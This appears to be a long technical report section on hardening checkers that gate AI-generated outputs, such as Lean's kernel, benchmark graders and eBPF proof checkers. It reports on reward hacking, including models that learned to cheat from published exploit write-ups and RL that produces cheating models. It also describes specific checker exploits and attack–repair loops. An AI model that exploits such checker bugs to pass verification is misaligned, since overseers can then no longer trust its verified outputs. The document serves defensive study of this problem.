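Reports of checker bugs may end up in the training data of later models. In the experiment by Golechha and colleagues, documents about exploits taught the models the facts but mostly didn't make them cheat more. Once reinforcement learning rewarded cheating, both Olmo models learned to do it from the documents alone, but neither GPT-OSS model did. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports the same effect in all four models tested, with nothing about exploits in the prompt. Published exploits can therefore probably help a generator that trains against a checker with the same weakness.

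Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that the danger depends heavily on whether the checker is repaired. On the original Terminal Bench graders, hints from public reports raised GPT-5.6-Sol's attack success rate from 44 to 88 percent. They also helped Opus 5 but made no difference to Gemini, which stayed at 23 percent. After the researchers moved the graders to a separate environment, attackers with hints did worse than attackers without them, possibly because the hints led them towards methods that no longer worked.

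Old bugs can remain exploitable long after they are fixed, because not everyone updates the checker. Lean's developers fixed the "apply?" bug in version 4.20.0. In August 2026, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* showed a proof by DeepSeek's smaller prover that used the same bug to pass Lean 4.9.0. Listing the proof's axioms exposed the missing step. The model may have learned this trick in its original training rather than from a publication, in which case secrecy wouldn't have prevented it.

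Publishing exploits also helps other developers repair their checkers and gives testers new places to look. A reasonable compromise is to report a bug privately, repair every checker that a gatekeeper uses, and then publish the details. Operators should keep the exploit as a permanent test in case a later change brings the bug back.

### What each attacker can establish

If the generator finds a false acceptance, operators know the checker is unsafe for this generator. If it finds nothing, they have evidence about the current version of the generator, with the tools and budget they gave it. That evidence is stronger if the generator did well at finding planted bugs, but it goes out of date when the generator is retrained.

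A weaker model with source access is the cheapest attacker to run. It can help remove many bugs early, perhaps before the generator exists. When it stops finding bugs, operators should switch to a stronger attacker rather than treat the checker as finished. In the October hardening experiment, stronger attackers could still fool many of the graders that a weaker model had repaired.

A clean result is most reassuring when it comes from a stronger model that searched at length, had the source code and found most of the planted bugs. Such a result suggests that the generator would have trouble finding a bug deliberately, though the generator might still hit one by chance during training. Operators also have to confine the stronger model during the test, because it may find ways around other safeguards besides the checker.

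A model from another developer can reveal bugs that the generator missed or didn't report. If it finds many, operators should distrust the generator's clean results on other parts of the gatekeeper. If it finds none, the two models may still miss the same bugs, so the result is weaker evidence than a fully independent test would give.

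## Whether repeated attack and repair converges

When rounds of attack and repair stop producing false acceptances, it is tempting to say that the process has converged. That could mean any of the following:

- This attacker found nothing more within its budget.
- No attacker up to a given strength would find anything.
- The checker makes no false acceptances at all.

A log of the attempts is enough to show that one attacker found nothing. Extending that result to other attackers requires statistics and assumptions about how they search. Showing that no false acceptances remain requires a proof. A gatekeeper's operators need a slightly weaker guarantee, that their generator won't find a false acceptance, even after any retraining while they rely on the checker.

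### De Moura's argument

In March 2026, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, argued that attack and repair should converge for a proof kernel, because a kernel of about 5,000 lines has finitely many bugs and AI speeds up finding and removing them.

Whether the number of bugs is finite depends on whether one counts attacks or repairs. The invented checker that lets a line cite itself accepts infinitely many bad proofs, because any false formula can be proved this way, but one added comparison stops them all. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses whether vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense, meaning roughly that there is always another one close by. The attacks on a 5,000-line program could be dense in this sense even if the repairs it needs are not. De Moura's premise is therefore reasonable if a bug means something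 that one repair removes.

But the bugs will run out only if the code stays the same apart from the repairs, each repair removes the whole class of errors without adding new ones, and the attackers can reach every bug. The later record of Lean offers a test of each condition.

Lean's code has kept changing. The Lean Language Reference lists 208 changes in version 4.33.0 alone, most of them far from the kernel. One change replaced the kernel's limit on deep recursion. Another gave a logical definition to floating-point numbers, which had been a black box to proofs. Compiled programs still use separate code for the same arithmetic, so that code now has to agree with the definition. The developers sensibly compared the two on a standard set of test cases, but Trail of Bits used a mismatch of this kind, in a text function, to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. That error affected every stable version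 of Lean up to 4.33.1. A gatekeeper can avoid such mismatches by refusing proofs that use compiled code. It can avoid changes to the kernel only if it stops updating, but then it also misses the repairs.

Some repairs were also too narrow at first. The July repair for the Collatz bug made the kernel check that the values it had been dropping were well typed. The August release notes from Lean (2026) describe a stricter rule. While defining a type such as "tree of A", a file may now mention only "tree of A" and not, for example, "tree of numbers". The kernel had not detected forbidden mentions in the dropped values because it checked only that those values were well typed. The notes don't describe this as a soundness bug, but the developers had to revisit the part of the kernel they had just repaired. They also added more checks against free variables after repairing Hulin's bug.

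There is less evidence that repairs to the kernel introduce errors. None of the soundness bugs that Lean's developers published in 2026 appears to have come from an earlier repair, although patches in the hacker–fixer experiments did create new openings for attack.

The attackers couldn't reach every bug. Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing in Lean's kernel in March, although the Collatz bug was probably already there. The overflow in Lean's reference counter needs so much memory that an attacker on a small machine could search forever without triggering it. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. No method can decide in every case which code is reachable, and one that could do so precisely and efficiently would solve software verification.

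De Moura is probably right that repeated attack and repair reduces the number of bugs. Lean's kernel very likely had fewer at the end of 2026 than in March, and AI found many of the ones the developers removed. But his argument doesn't show how many are left or when they will run out, and operators need to know that before they can stop testing.

### Procedures that are guaranteed to end

Computer scientists have studied a process similar to the hacker–fixer loop, called counterexample-guided synthesis. A learner proposes a program, and an oracle either approves it or returns an input on which it fails. The learner then proposes a program that handles every counterexample so far. The learner corresponds to the fixer, the oracle to the hacker, and each counterexample to an output that the checker wrongly accepts or rejects.

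*Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) states that this procedure always finds a correct program if the set of candidates is finite and contains one. Every counterexample eliminates at least the current candidate, so the learner never proposes the same program twice and eventually runs out of incorrect ones. With infinitely many candidates, the procedure may never end.

The self-citing line shows how the loop can fail to converge. Suppose the attacker submits a proof in which line 1 cites itself, and the fixer bans only line 1 from doing so. The attacker then has line 2 cite itself, the fixer bans that too, and the loop continues forever, even though each repair is correct and each attack is new. A fixer that requires every cited line to come before the line that cites it finishes in one round.

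Limiting the length of the checker makes the number of candidates finite but doesn't help much in practice. A program of 5,000 lines with 40 characters each has 200,000 characters, so even with only two characters to choose from, there would be 2^200,000 candidates. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) notes that speed can still be a problem when termination is certain, and proves that the synthesis problem is NP-hard for a large class of these methods, even on finite domains. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

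The same work also covers learners with limited memory. The guarantee that a rejected program never returns depends on keeping a record of why it failed. A fixer that discards an old exploit can restore a checker it has already rejected, which is another reason to keep every exploit as a permanent test.

*Are There Good Mistakes?* finds that always using minimal counterexamples doesn't let the procedure solve any problems it couldn't already solve. Restricting counterexamples to a size set by earlier examples makes some new problems solvable and some old ones unsolvable. Cutting a long exploit down to a few lines, as Gopinathan did with the Collatz file, helps people understand the bug, but according to this result it doesn't make an endless loop of attack and repair finish.

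All this assumes that the oracle finds a counterexample whenever one exists. A language model or a fuzzer isn't guaranteed to do that. When it finds nothing, the checker would count as correct under the theory, but the attacker may have missed a counterexample.

The double-oracle algorithm comes from game theory and applies to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side starts with a few strategies. The algorithm solves this small game, which usually means finding the best probabilities for mixing the strategies. Each side then adds its best response to the other's mixture, and the process repeats until neither side can improve by adding a strategy. In a finite game the algorithm always stops, because there are only so many strategies to add, and the result is an equilibrium of the full game.

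An equilibrium may still include successful attacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that the operators can choose among three checkers and that each accepts exactly one of three exploits:

| | Exploit 1 | Exploit 2 | Exploit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Checker B | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Checker C | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The algorithm might start with checker A and exploit 1. The operators then add checker B, the attacker adds exploit 2, the operators add checker C, and the attacker adds exploit 3. The operators now pick a checker at random for each output, and the attacker picks an exploit at random. The attacker succeeds a third of the time, and neither side can do better. The procedure has converged mathematically, but that success rate is too high for a gatekeeper. It falls to zero only if someone adds a checker that rejects all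 three exploits.

Reaching the equilibrium can also take a very long time. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds grows exponentially in some games. These are worst cases, and some rely on unfavorable assumptions, such as that the algorithm picks an unhelpful response whenever several are equally good. The paper leaves open whether the number of rounds still grows exponentially in certain types of game without those assumptions.

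Neither result covers an attacker whose abilities grow. Both assume that each side can always find the best response from a set that is fixed at the start. The set of files that anyone could submit to a checker is fixed, but an attacker can use only the attacks it finds, and a better model can find more of them. When the model improves, the operators therefore have to repeat a search that had ended without a counterexample. If the number of bugs is finite, these repeated searches will eventually find nothing too, but the operators can't tell from the theorems whether the next model will find another bug.

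### How much a clean run rules out

Operators have to stop testing at some point, so they need to know what a series of failed attacks is worth. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success and that n attempts in a row fail. With 95 percent confidence, the success rate per attempt is then below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is about 3/n.

| Failed attempts | Upper limit on the success rate per attempt |
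|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 percent |

Three failed attempts therefore rule out very little, yet they were enough for a checker to be labeled "robust" in the June hacker–fixer loop. The loop also ran for up to ten rounds and stopped at the first clean one, in which all three attempts failed, and this weakens the evidence further. Suppose the patches did nothing and each attempt still had a 50 percent chance of success. A round would be clean one time in eight, and the chance of at least one clean round in ten would be 74 percent, so an unrepaired checker would probably get the label. To avoid this, operators should run a final test of a fixed size after the loop ends and count only the attempts in that test.

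A low success rate per attempt is also not enough when the generator makes many attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds on average, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If a rate of 1 percent is still possible after 300 failed attempts, then 1,000 attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success. To be 95 percent confident that a generator making a million attempts has at most a 1 percent chance of getting through, testers would need to see about 300 million failed attempts and no successes. A fuzzer can make that many attempts on a fast checker, but a language-model agent that takes several minutes per attempt can't.

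De Moura's premise allows a more hopeful calculation. Suppose that the checker has N bugs, that attempts are independent, and that every discovery leads to a perfect repair. A bug that each attempt hits with probability p survives n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers will almost certainly have found the common bugs, and the very rare ones contribute little to the danger. The worst case is a bug with a p of about 1/n. Adding up the worst case for all N bugs shows that the chance of success on the next attempt is at most about

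0.37 × N / n.

So the risk falls steadily with more testing, even if nobody knows how rare the individual bugs are, but it falls slowly. If there are 20 bugs and testers make as many attempts as the generator later will, the expected number of bugs the generator finds could still be as high as five. To bring that number below 0.01, testers would need to make roughly 740 times as many attempts as the generator.

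Both calculations apply only to attackers that search in the same way. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that in 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan ran three models 100 times each on Linux code with a known flaw. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found the flaw, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 3 runs and OpenAI's o3 found it in 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 100 failures put an upper limit of about 3 percent on its own success rate, but not on o3's. Even o3 would have missed the flaw in all of three attempts 78 percent of the time.

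### Estimating what the search has missed

A search provides more information than the number of failed attempts. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers during the Second World War, found a way to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies their method to a fuzzing campaign that has found no bugs.

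Marcel Böhme, a specialist in software testing, built a larger framework on the idea in *STADS* (2018). It treats testing like an ecologist's survey, with each path through the program as a species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will show a new species is

number of species seen exactly once / number of inputs.

In the simplest case, each input shows one species. Any given input then adds a new species to those shown by the other inputs only if its species appeared once. The share of such inputs therefore indicates how often one more input would add a new species. In one of Böhme's examples, this estimate fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing to 8 in ten million after a day. A new bug counts as a new species, so the chance of finding one on the next input should be no higher than the estimate. The tester can stop once the estimate falls below an agreed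 level.

In practice the estimate is often far too high. Here the species are pieces of code, and one input can run many of them. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of the program and runs a long stretch of new code. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. The paper's remedy is to count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code no other input ran. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate becomes 0.03. On real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

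For a proof checker, an estimate that is too low is the bigger danger. The self-citing line runs exactly the same code as a valid citation. Once a fuzzer has run all the code it can reach many times, no piece of that code has been run only once, so the estimate drops to zero whether or not the bug is there. If testers use code coverage to define species, they can estimate only how much new code to expect. For logic bugs, they have to fall back on counting failed attacks.

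The standard calculation also assumes that the chance of finding a given error stays the same throughout the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that this chance rises when the fuzzer learns from earlier inputs, and they propose estimators that allow for this. These corrections may not be enough for a language model that reads its failed attempts and rethinks its approach, because it changes much more than a fuzzer does. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), such estimates cover only an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer of similar or lower efficiency, and a gatekeeper's generator may well exceed both limits.

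Planted bugs can show how hard an attacker is trying, and testers can also use them to estimate how many real bugs are left. If testers plant 20 bugs and the attacker finds 16 of them along with 8 real ones, it has found 80 percent of the planted bugs. If it has also found 80 percent of the real ones, there were 10 real bugs and two are left. This estimate assumes that real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful.

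Operators also learn little from this method when the attacker finds no real bugs, because scaling up a count of zero still gives zero. Even an attacker that finds 18 of 20 planted bugs could, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, miss up to 28 percent of bugs of that kind.

Using two attackers is a way to estimate how many bugs remain without planting any. If one finds 12 real bugs, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, then the second attacker found half of the first one's bugs. If it also found half of all bugs, there are 20 in total, and the two attackers together have found 16, leaving 4. This only works if the attackers search independently. Language models share many blind spots, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

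### Whether old code runs out of bugs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that Google had used more than 25,000 machines since 2016 to fuzz its own software and open-source projects. The machines found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 other projects. As developers fix the bugs, the same effort finds fewer new ones, so the supply of bugs does shrink, at least for this method of searching.

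Böhme and Falk measured how fast the benefit of more fuzzing shrinks, in tests that took more than four processor-years on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more new bug in the same time might take twice as many machines, the next one twice as many again, and so on.

This makes sense if some bugs are far rarer than others. Suppose a program has one bug triggered by a tenth of all inputs, another by a hundredth, another by a thousandth, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs tested then reveals about one more bug.

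Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example in which Google has stopped finding bugs on its 25,000 machines, runs the same fuzzers on 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker with 250 million machines and the same fuzzers would find at most five more in a month. This favors a defender who has more computing power than the generator. However, the law is an extrapolation. Böhme and Falk rescaled the timing of recorded runs instead of running millions of machines, and their direct data on vulnerabilities come from 25 programs with one known vulnerability each. The law also applies only to an attacker that uses the same fuzzer.

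A new testing method can find bugs after an old one has stopped finding them. The database SQLite had already been fuzzed heavily when Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory error in it in 2024. According to TechRadar's *One of Google's "big AI" projects uncovered some serious security threats*, the existing fuzzing setup didn't include the relevant extensions. Google's researchers corrected this and fuzzed for another 150 CPU-hours, but still didn't find the error. Two years later, Anthropic took nine logic bugs from SQLite for its benchmark. A tester looking only at the fuzzing results might have thought SQLite was nearly free of bugs.

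Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* conjectures that twelve different fuzzers running for a month will find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. The SQLite case supports this conjecture, and using a variety of fuzzers would be a sensible way for a gatekeeper's operators to divide their budget. Microsoft says that, from a security standpoint, fuzzing should continue "indefinitely", with cost as the only reason to stop.

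Lean's kernel and the code around it are the closest example of a proof checker attacked by several AI-assisted searches in turn. The searches found no soundness bug in March 2026 and two in July. The developers' own review of the surrounding code found three more by August, and the audit with OpenAI's models found another three by September. The counts don't decline, but this doesn't show that the supply of bugs is endless, because the later searchers had stronger models and could study the earlier bugs. Breitner's description of the year as a short spike would suggest that the bugs are running out only if people searched just as hard in the autumn, because discoveries would also drop if people had stopped looking or were waiting for better models.

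To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the same model with the same budget on successive versions of a kernel. If that model found fewer bugs with each version but a newer model didn't, the kernel would be running out only of bugs the older model can find. No published study appears to have done this for a proof checker. For other kinds of checkers, such as the eBPF verifier and the zero-knowledge virtual machines, new tools have so far kept finding new bugs.

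Age alone doesn't seem to protect a proof assistant. In July 2026, after the false Collatz proof, Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* pointed out that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. It said a monstrous new bug could turn up the next day.

### The wager on Lean

In September 2026, two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether a false proof would soon fool Lean's experts. One has a background in computer security, and the other writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean.

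The security specialist wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that meets these terms:

- It passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
- It is flawed, either because it exploits a bug in Lean or because the theorem subtly fails to state what it should.
- Nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours.

Both expect more soundness bugs in Lean and more models that exploit them, so neither believes attack and repair will remove every false acceptance soon. They disagree about whether people will notice a false proof quickly.

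The security specialist argues that AI companies have a strong financial reason to train models against Lean, because it gives clear rewards for correct proofs. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and there is no reason Lean should be an exception. He is unsure whether OpenAI's people found all their Lean bugs deliberately or found some because a model cheated during training. He also doubts that anyone can list every route of attack in advance. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program changes the contents of memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, and a harmless-looking proof might conceivably do something similar.

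The Lean programmer answers that an attacker's options in Lean are limited and that investigators have many ways to look for them. If people suspect a kernel bug, they can load the text file that Comparator produces into a fresh copy of Lean and examine every definition with their own tools. A trick that fools the kernel will often fail such a test. For example, writing the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code exposes it, and a program could run the same test on every definition in a submission. Metaprogramming tricks need certain unusual commands, and a text search can find many of these.

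This argument is strong when the exploit and the file are both short. The Lean programmer worries more about exploits inside enormous proofs, since a language model can easily write 100 million lines, and he admits that his analysis barely covers wrongly stated theorems. Automated tests can handle that volume, but they are additional checkers, and if a developer included them in training, the generator would learn to pass them too. They are more useful if the operators keep them out of training and use them only to investigate.

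A win for the Lean programmer would reassure a gatekeeper's operators only a little. The wager is about proofs that experts choose to examine, but experts would rarely examine a gatekeeper's outputs, and a harmful output could do its damage within 48 hours.

The wager is open until September 2027, and no proof known by December 2026 clearly meets its terms. The false Collatz proof came too early. One of the bettors also noted that any reviewer could find the trick, as Kumar had used the bug playfully to promote his company. The Riemann Hypothesis proof from November meets most of the terms, but it has no known flaw. If someone found one now, the security specialist would have a good claim to the money.

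A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how the wager could depend on how a theorem is stated. OpenAI announced it in September as a solution to one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a $1 million prize. De Moura said in an October interview with Superinteressante, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that members of the Lean community had checked the proof's hundreds of thousands of lines with checkers they had built themselves, and that it had passed. According to the magazine, mathematicians were still debating whether the proof answers the original question. The security specialist could win with this proof only if it appeared after the bet began and the mismatch with the original question was a subtle flaw in the Lean statement that experts took at least two days to find.

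## Proving the checker correct, and what remains to test

Attack and repair can make false acceptances rarer, but a run that finds none doesn't show that none are left. To prove that none are left, people define mathematically what the checker's code does, show that it accepts only valid outputs, and have a proof assistant check every step of the argument.

The theorem has the form "for every output x, if the checker accepts x, then x is valid". It covers outputs that no tester thought of, including any that a future model might produce.

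Trying to prove a checker correct can expose a bug, as the invented checker that lets a line cite itself shows. The natural argument goes through an accepted proof line by line and shows that each line is true if all the earlier ones are. When a line repeats a line it cites, this works only if the cited line comes earlier. The code doesn't guarantee this because the programmer left out the comparison that would check it, so the argument fails at that step.

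### What the theorem assumes

Proving the theorem first requires defining "valid" and describing how the program behaves. The proof often has two stages. The first is to write the checker as a mathematical function and prove that the function accepts only valid outputs. The second is to prove that the real program accepts an output only if the function does. This second stage relies on a model of the programming language, and usually also on a compiler and a processor that behave as the model predicts.

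Logic also limits what Lean can prove about its own checker. Suppose someone proved in Lean, with no extra assumptions, that the checker never accepts a proof of False. If the checker also accepts every proof that Lean's rules allow, this would show that Lean's logic is consistent. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent logic with basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent logic can, because it can prove anything, so such a proof would be poor evidence that Lean's logic is consistent.

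There are several ways around this:

- Add an axiom. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) expects this to be necessary for any proof in higher-order logic (HOL) that HOL itself is sound.
- Prove only that the checker follows the rules of its logic, and argue separately that the rules are consistent.
- Use a strong logic to verify a checker for a much weaker one.

Proving that a gatekeeper's checker follows its rules would already be very useful, because the soundness bugs found in Lean in 2026 appear to have been errors in applying the rules, not contradictions in the rules.

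### Keel's theorem

Researchers at Rutgers University presented Keel, a verified checker for a weak logic, in November 2026. Keel runs inside Linux and helps the eBPF verifier accept safe programs it would otherwise reject.

The verifier rejects some safe programs because it tracks each value separately. Suppose a program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes n bytes, and the second starts at byte n and takes at most 800 − n, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier stores only that the start and the length are each between 0 and 800. Under those bounds the second record could end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

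A system called BCF lets the user supply the missing argument. The verifier writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and breaks the safety condition. A solver outside the operating system's core looks for a proof that the formula can't be true, and a checker inside the core checks the proof. This is close to what Necula and Lee proposed in 1996. BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of C, and nobody had verified it.

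*Keel* replaces that checker. Its main theorem is that if the new checker accepts a proof against a formula, no values of the variables make the formula true. The researchers showed that each of the checker's 50 rules produces only conclusions that follow from the formula and the earlier steps. An accepted proof must end in a contradiction, so any values that made the formula true would also make the contradiction true, which is impossible.

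One of the rules applies equations from a table, and each equation needs its own proof. For three of BCF's equations the proof failed. Two of them share a bug, in a signed and an unsigned version. The signed version involves the comparison y × a < x × a. According to the equation, this holds exactly when three conditions are met:

- y and x are different
- a is not zero
- "y < x" and "a > 0" are both true or both false.

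This is correct for ordinary integers, but computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. With y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the comparison becomes −128 < 0, which is true. But 64 < 0 is false and 2 > 0 is true, so the third condition fails. The researchers used this error to build a 13-step proof against any formula, which BCF's checker accepts. An attacker could use such a proof to get an unsafe program past a safety check.

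BCF's checker also accepted two kinds of proof step without checking them. These made up 7.2 percent of the steps in the proofs from BCF's evaluation, so honest users had relied on them without noticing anything wrong.

The operating system can't run Lean, so the researchers also had to verify a C program. They defined a small part of C inside Lean, wrote the checker in it, and proved that the checker accepts a proof only if the mathematical version does. They also proved that it makes no memory errors, frees all the memory it uses, and finishes within time and memory limits proportional to the input's size. A 268-line program then prints the checker as ordinary C.

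### Keel's trusted base

The researchers list what they still trust: the eBPF verifier that writes the formula, their definitions of fixed-width arithmetic and of the C fragment, their description of the operating system's functions, the printing program, and the C compiler. The list should also include Lean and the processor.

Trusting Lean carries some risk because the researchers used AI, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to develop the proofs, and in 2026 AI found several ways to make Lean accept a proof of False. But an error in Lean is less dangerous here than in a gatekeeper that runs Lean on every output, because a generator that submits outputs to Keel never interacts with Lean. Lean has to check the proofs about Keel only when someone changes the checker, and people can recheck those proofs with other kernels before deployment.

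### Fuzzing a verified checker

The researchers also fuzzed Keel, because the compiled program might not behave as their model of C predicts. They mutated about 1,700 real certificates (files containing a formula and its proof) by changing raw bytes or replacing whole terms and steps. They ran Keel and BCF's checker side by side on about 64 million of the mutated certificates, in four half-hour campaigns. Keel never crashed, hung, leaked memory or made a memory error.

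In BCF's checker, fuzzing exposed five of the 13 bugs, two of which nobody had found in any other way.

| How the researchers found the bug | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| A soundness proof failed | 2 |
| Comparing the code with Keel's specification | 6 |
| Both comparing the code and fuzzing | 3 |
| Fuzzing only | 2 |

One of the two bugs found only by fuzzing was in a rule that treats joining strings of bits as if the order didn't matter. Joining 00000001 and 00000000 gives 256, but in the opposite order they give 1. The other was in the code that writes error messages. The checker correctly rejected a bad step and then crashed while printing it.

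The fuzzer also rediscovered two of the three faulty equations. The researchers don't credit it with any of the six bugs they found only by comparing the code with the specification. One of those bugs appears only when a formula is nested more than 64 levels deep, and random changes rarely produce such formulas.

Keel made the fuzzing more effective by serving as a test oracle, much as the verified WebAssembly interpreter does for Wasmtime. If BCF's checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, either BCF's checker had a bug or the step was valid but outside Keel's specification. The researchers inspected each of these steps by hand.

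AI tools compared the code with the specification, which helped find nine of the 13 bugs. Knowing the rules helped the search, as it did in Anthropic's benchmark, so a written specification is useful even if nobody finishes the proof.

### Candle

Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), HOL Light's kernel has a few hundred lines of code, which makes it much easier to verify than Lean's.

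A small kernel can still depend on an unsafe programming language. HOL Light is written in OCaml, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* describes two loopholes in OCaml. One feature defeats the type system, which is supposed to stop other code from creating theorems without the kernel. OCaml also allowed programs to change text after creating it, so someone could prove one theorem and then edit its text to state another.

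In *Steps towards Verified Implementations of HOL Light*, Myreen, Owens and Kumar had verified each kernel function but not yet the whole system. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues completed the verification in *Candle* (2022). They proved that the machine code that runs exports only facts that are valid in higher-order logic. Candle is written in CakeML, a related language with a verified compiler, so people don't have to trust an ordinary compiler as they do with Keel.

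The researchers did the proof in HOL4, another proof assistant for higher-order logic, so by Gödel's limit they need some assumption beyond the logic itself. They also have to trust HOL4 and the processor. Even so, Candle is the best evidence so far that people can verify a complete proof assistant. It took a long time, with work on the verified language and kernel already under way in 2014.

### Lean4lean

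Lean is harder to verify. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker that could process all of Lean's main mathematics library and ran 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel, but Carneiro had only begun to verify the checker itself.

Carneiro wanted to prove that whatever lean4lean accepts follows Lean's typing rules. That proof needs some form of the property that any two types of the same expression are equal under Lean's rules. Carneiro had published a proof of this property, but one of its lemmas turned out to be wrong, so he downgraded the result to a conjecture. He still believed the property held, and his earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent didn't depend on it. But that consistency proof was for Lean 3, and it didn't apply directly to Lean 4 because of added features such as nested types.

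Lean4lean deliberately does essentially the same things in the same order as the official C++ kernel, so that a proof about lean4lean would also be strong evidence about the kernel. The disadvantage is that it also reproduced the kernel's missing checks, including the one on nested types that allowed the false Collatz proof.

Verification could have caught the missing check, but only after someone had specified which nested type definitions are valid. In 2024 lean4lean could already process these definitions, though little of the theory behind them existed. De Moura was probably right that finishing the verification would have exposed the bug, but the part containing the bug was among those still unverified.

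Lean4lean depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and it shares the data structure for expressions with the official kernel. Even a finished proof about Lean4lean's source code would not cover faults in any of these, so they would still need testing.

### Two faults outside the proofs

In 2026, tests of a verified compression library called lean-zip exposed this kind of fault. Ten AI agents had written the library and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original.

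*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip for about 19 hours. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent launched 16 fuzzers, which ran the library 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they found two other faults.

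The first was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. When n was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

The second was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, for which nobody had stated or proved any theorems. The code accepted a file's listed size without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the library run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the real one.

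These results support verification, since 105 million runs exposed no bugs in the code that the proofs covered. The author compares this with earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which random programs exposed bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization steps. But the runtime is also part of the trusted base of any checker written in Lean, so a generator could attack a fully verified checker through a fault like the first one.

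The overflow in lean-zip's tests let a program misbehave but did not make any theorem false. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September is a more serious case. It relied on the result of compiled code, so an error in that code made a false theorem provable.

If a checker's correctness proof in Lean relies on compiled code, a compiler bug could lead Lean to accept a false theorem. People who verify a checker in Lean should therefore list the axioms that the correctness proof uses. Keel's theorems about the checker use only Lean's three standard axioms, so they don't have this weakness. The proof that relates Keel's C fragment to an established model of C uses two more axioms, for external functions and inline assembly.

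### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A sound checker guarantees that a proof establishes its theorem, but the theorem may not be what people wanted. For example, Lean-zip's round-trip theorem would also hold for a compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that files get smaller, or that the program can safely open a file someone else made.

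Keel depends on the eBPF verifier in the same way. If the verifier mistakenly wrote a formula for a buffer of 8,000 bytes instead of 800, Keel would correctly accept a proof that the program stays within 8,000 bytes, and the program could overwrite memory outside the buffer. Comparator can confirm that a Lean submission proves the requested theorem, but it can't confirm that the theorem was a sensible one to request.

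An optimizing generator makes this worse, because it will tend to find the easiest output that meets the specification. Suppose people ask for a controller that never overloads a power line. A controller that switches off the whole grid meets that requirement, and proving that it does may be much easier than proving the same for a useful controller. The proof is valid, so neither a better kernel nor a second one would reject it.

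Operators can attack a specification much as they attack a checker, by asking a model for outputs that satisfy it in an obviously unwanted way. They can then correct the specification. Judging the results is the hard part, because an accepted proof of 0 = 1 is always an error, but someone has to decide whether an unusual controller is bad or just unfamiliar.

Some tests take less work. Operators can collect outputs they know to be harmful and confirm that each one violates the specification. They should also confirm that the specification's assumptions can all hold at once. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and the generator can prove that every controller is safe.

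### Whether to prove or keep testing

Keel shows how much work a proof can take. Its checker, model of C and proofs total about 95,000 lines of Lean, for a C program of 6,616 lines. More than half of the Lean proves that the C program agrees with the mathematical version. The fuzzing took only two hours, although it benefited from a verified checker for comparison.

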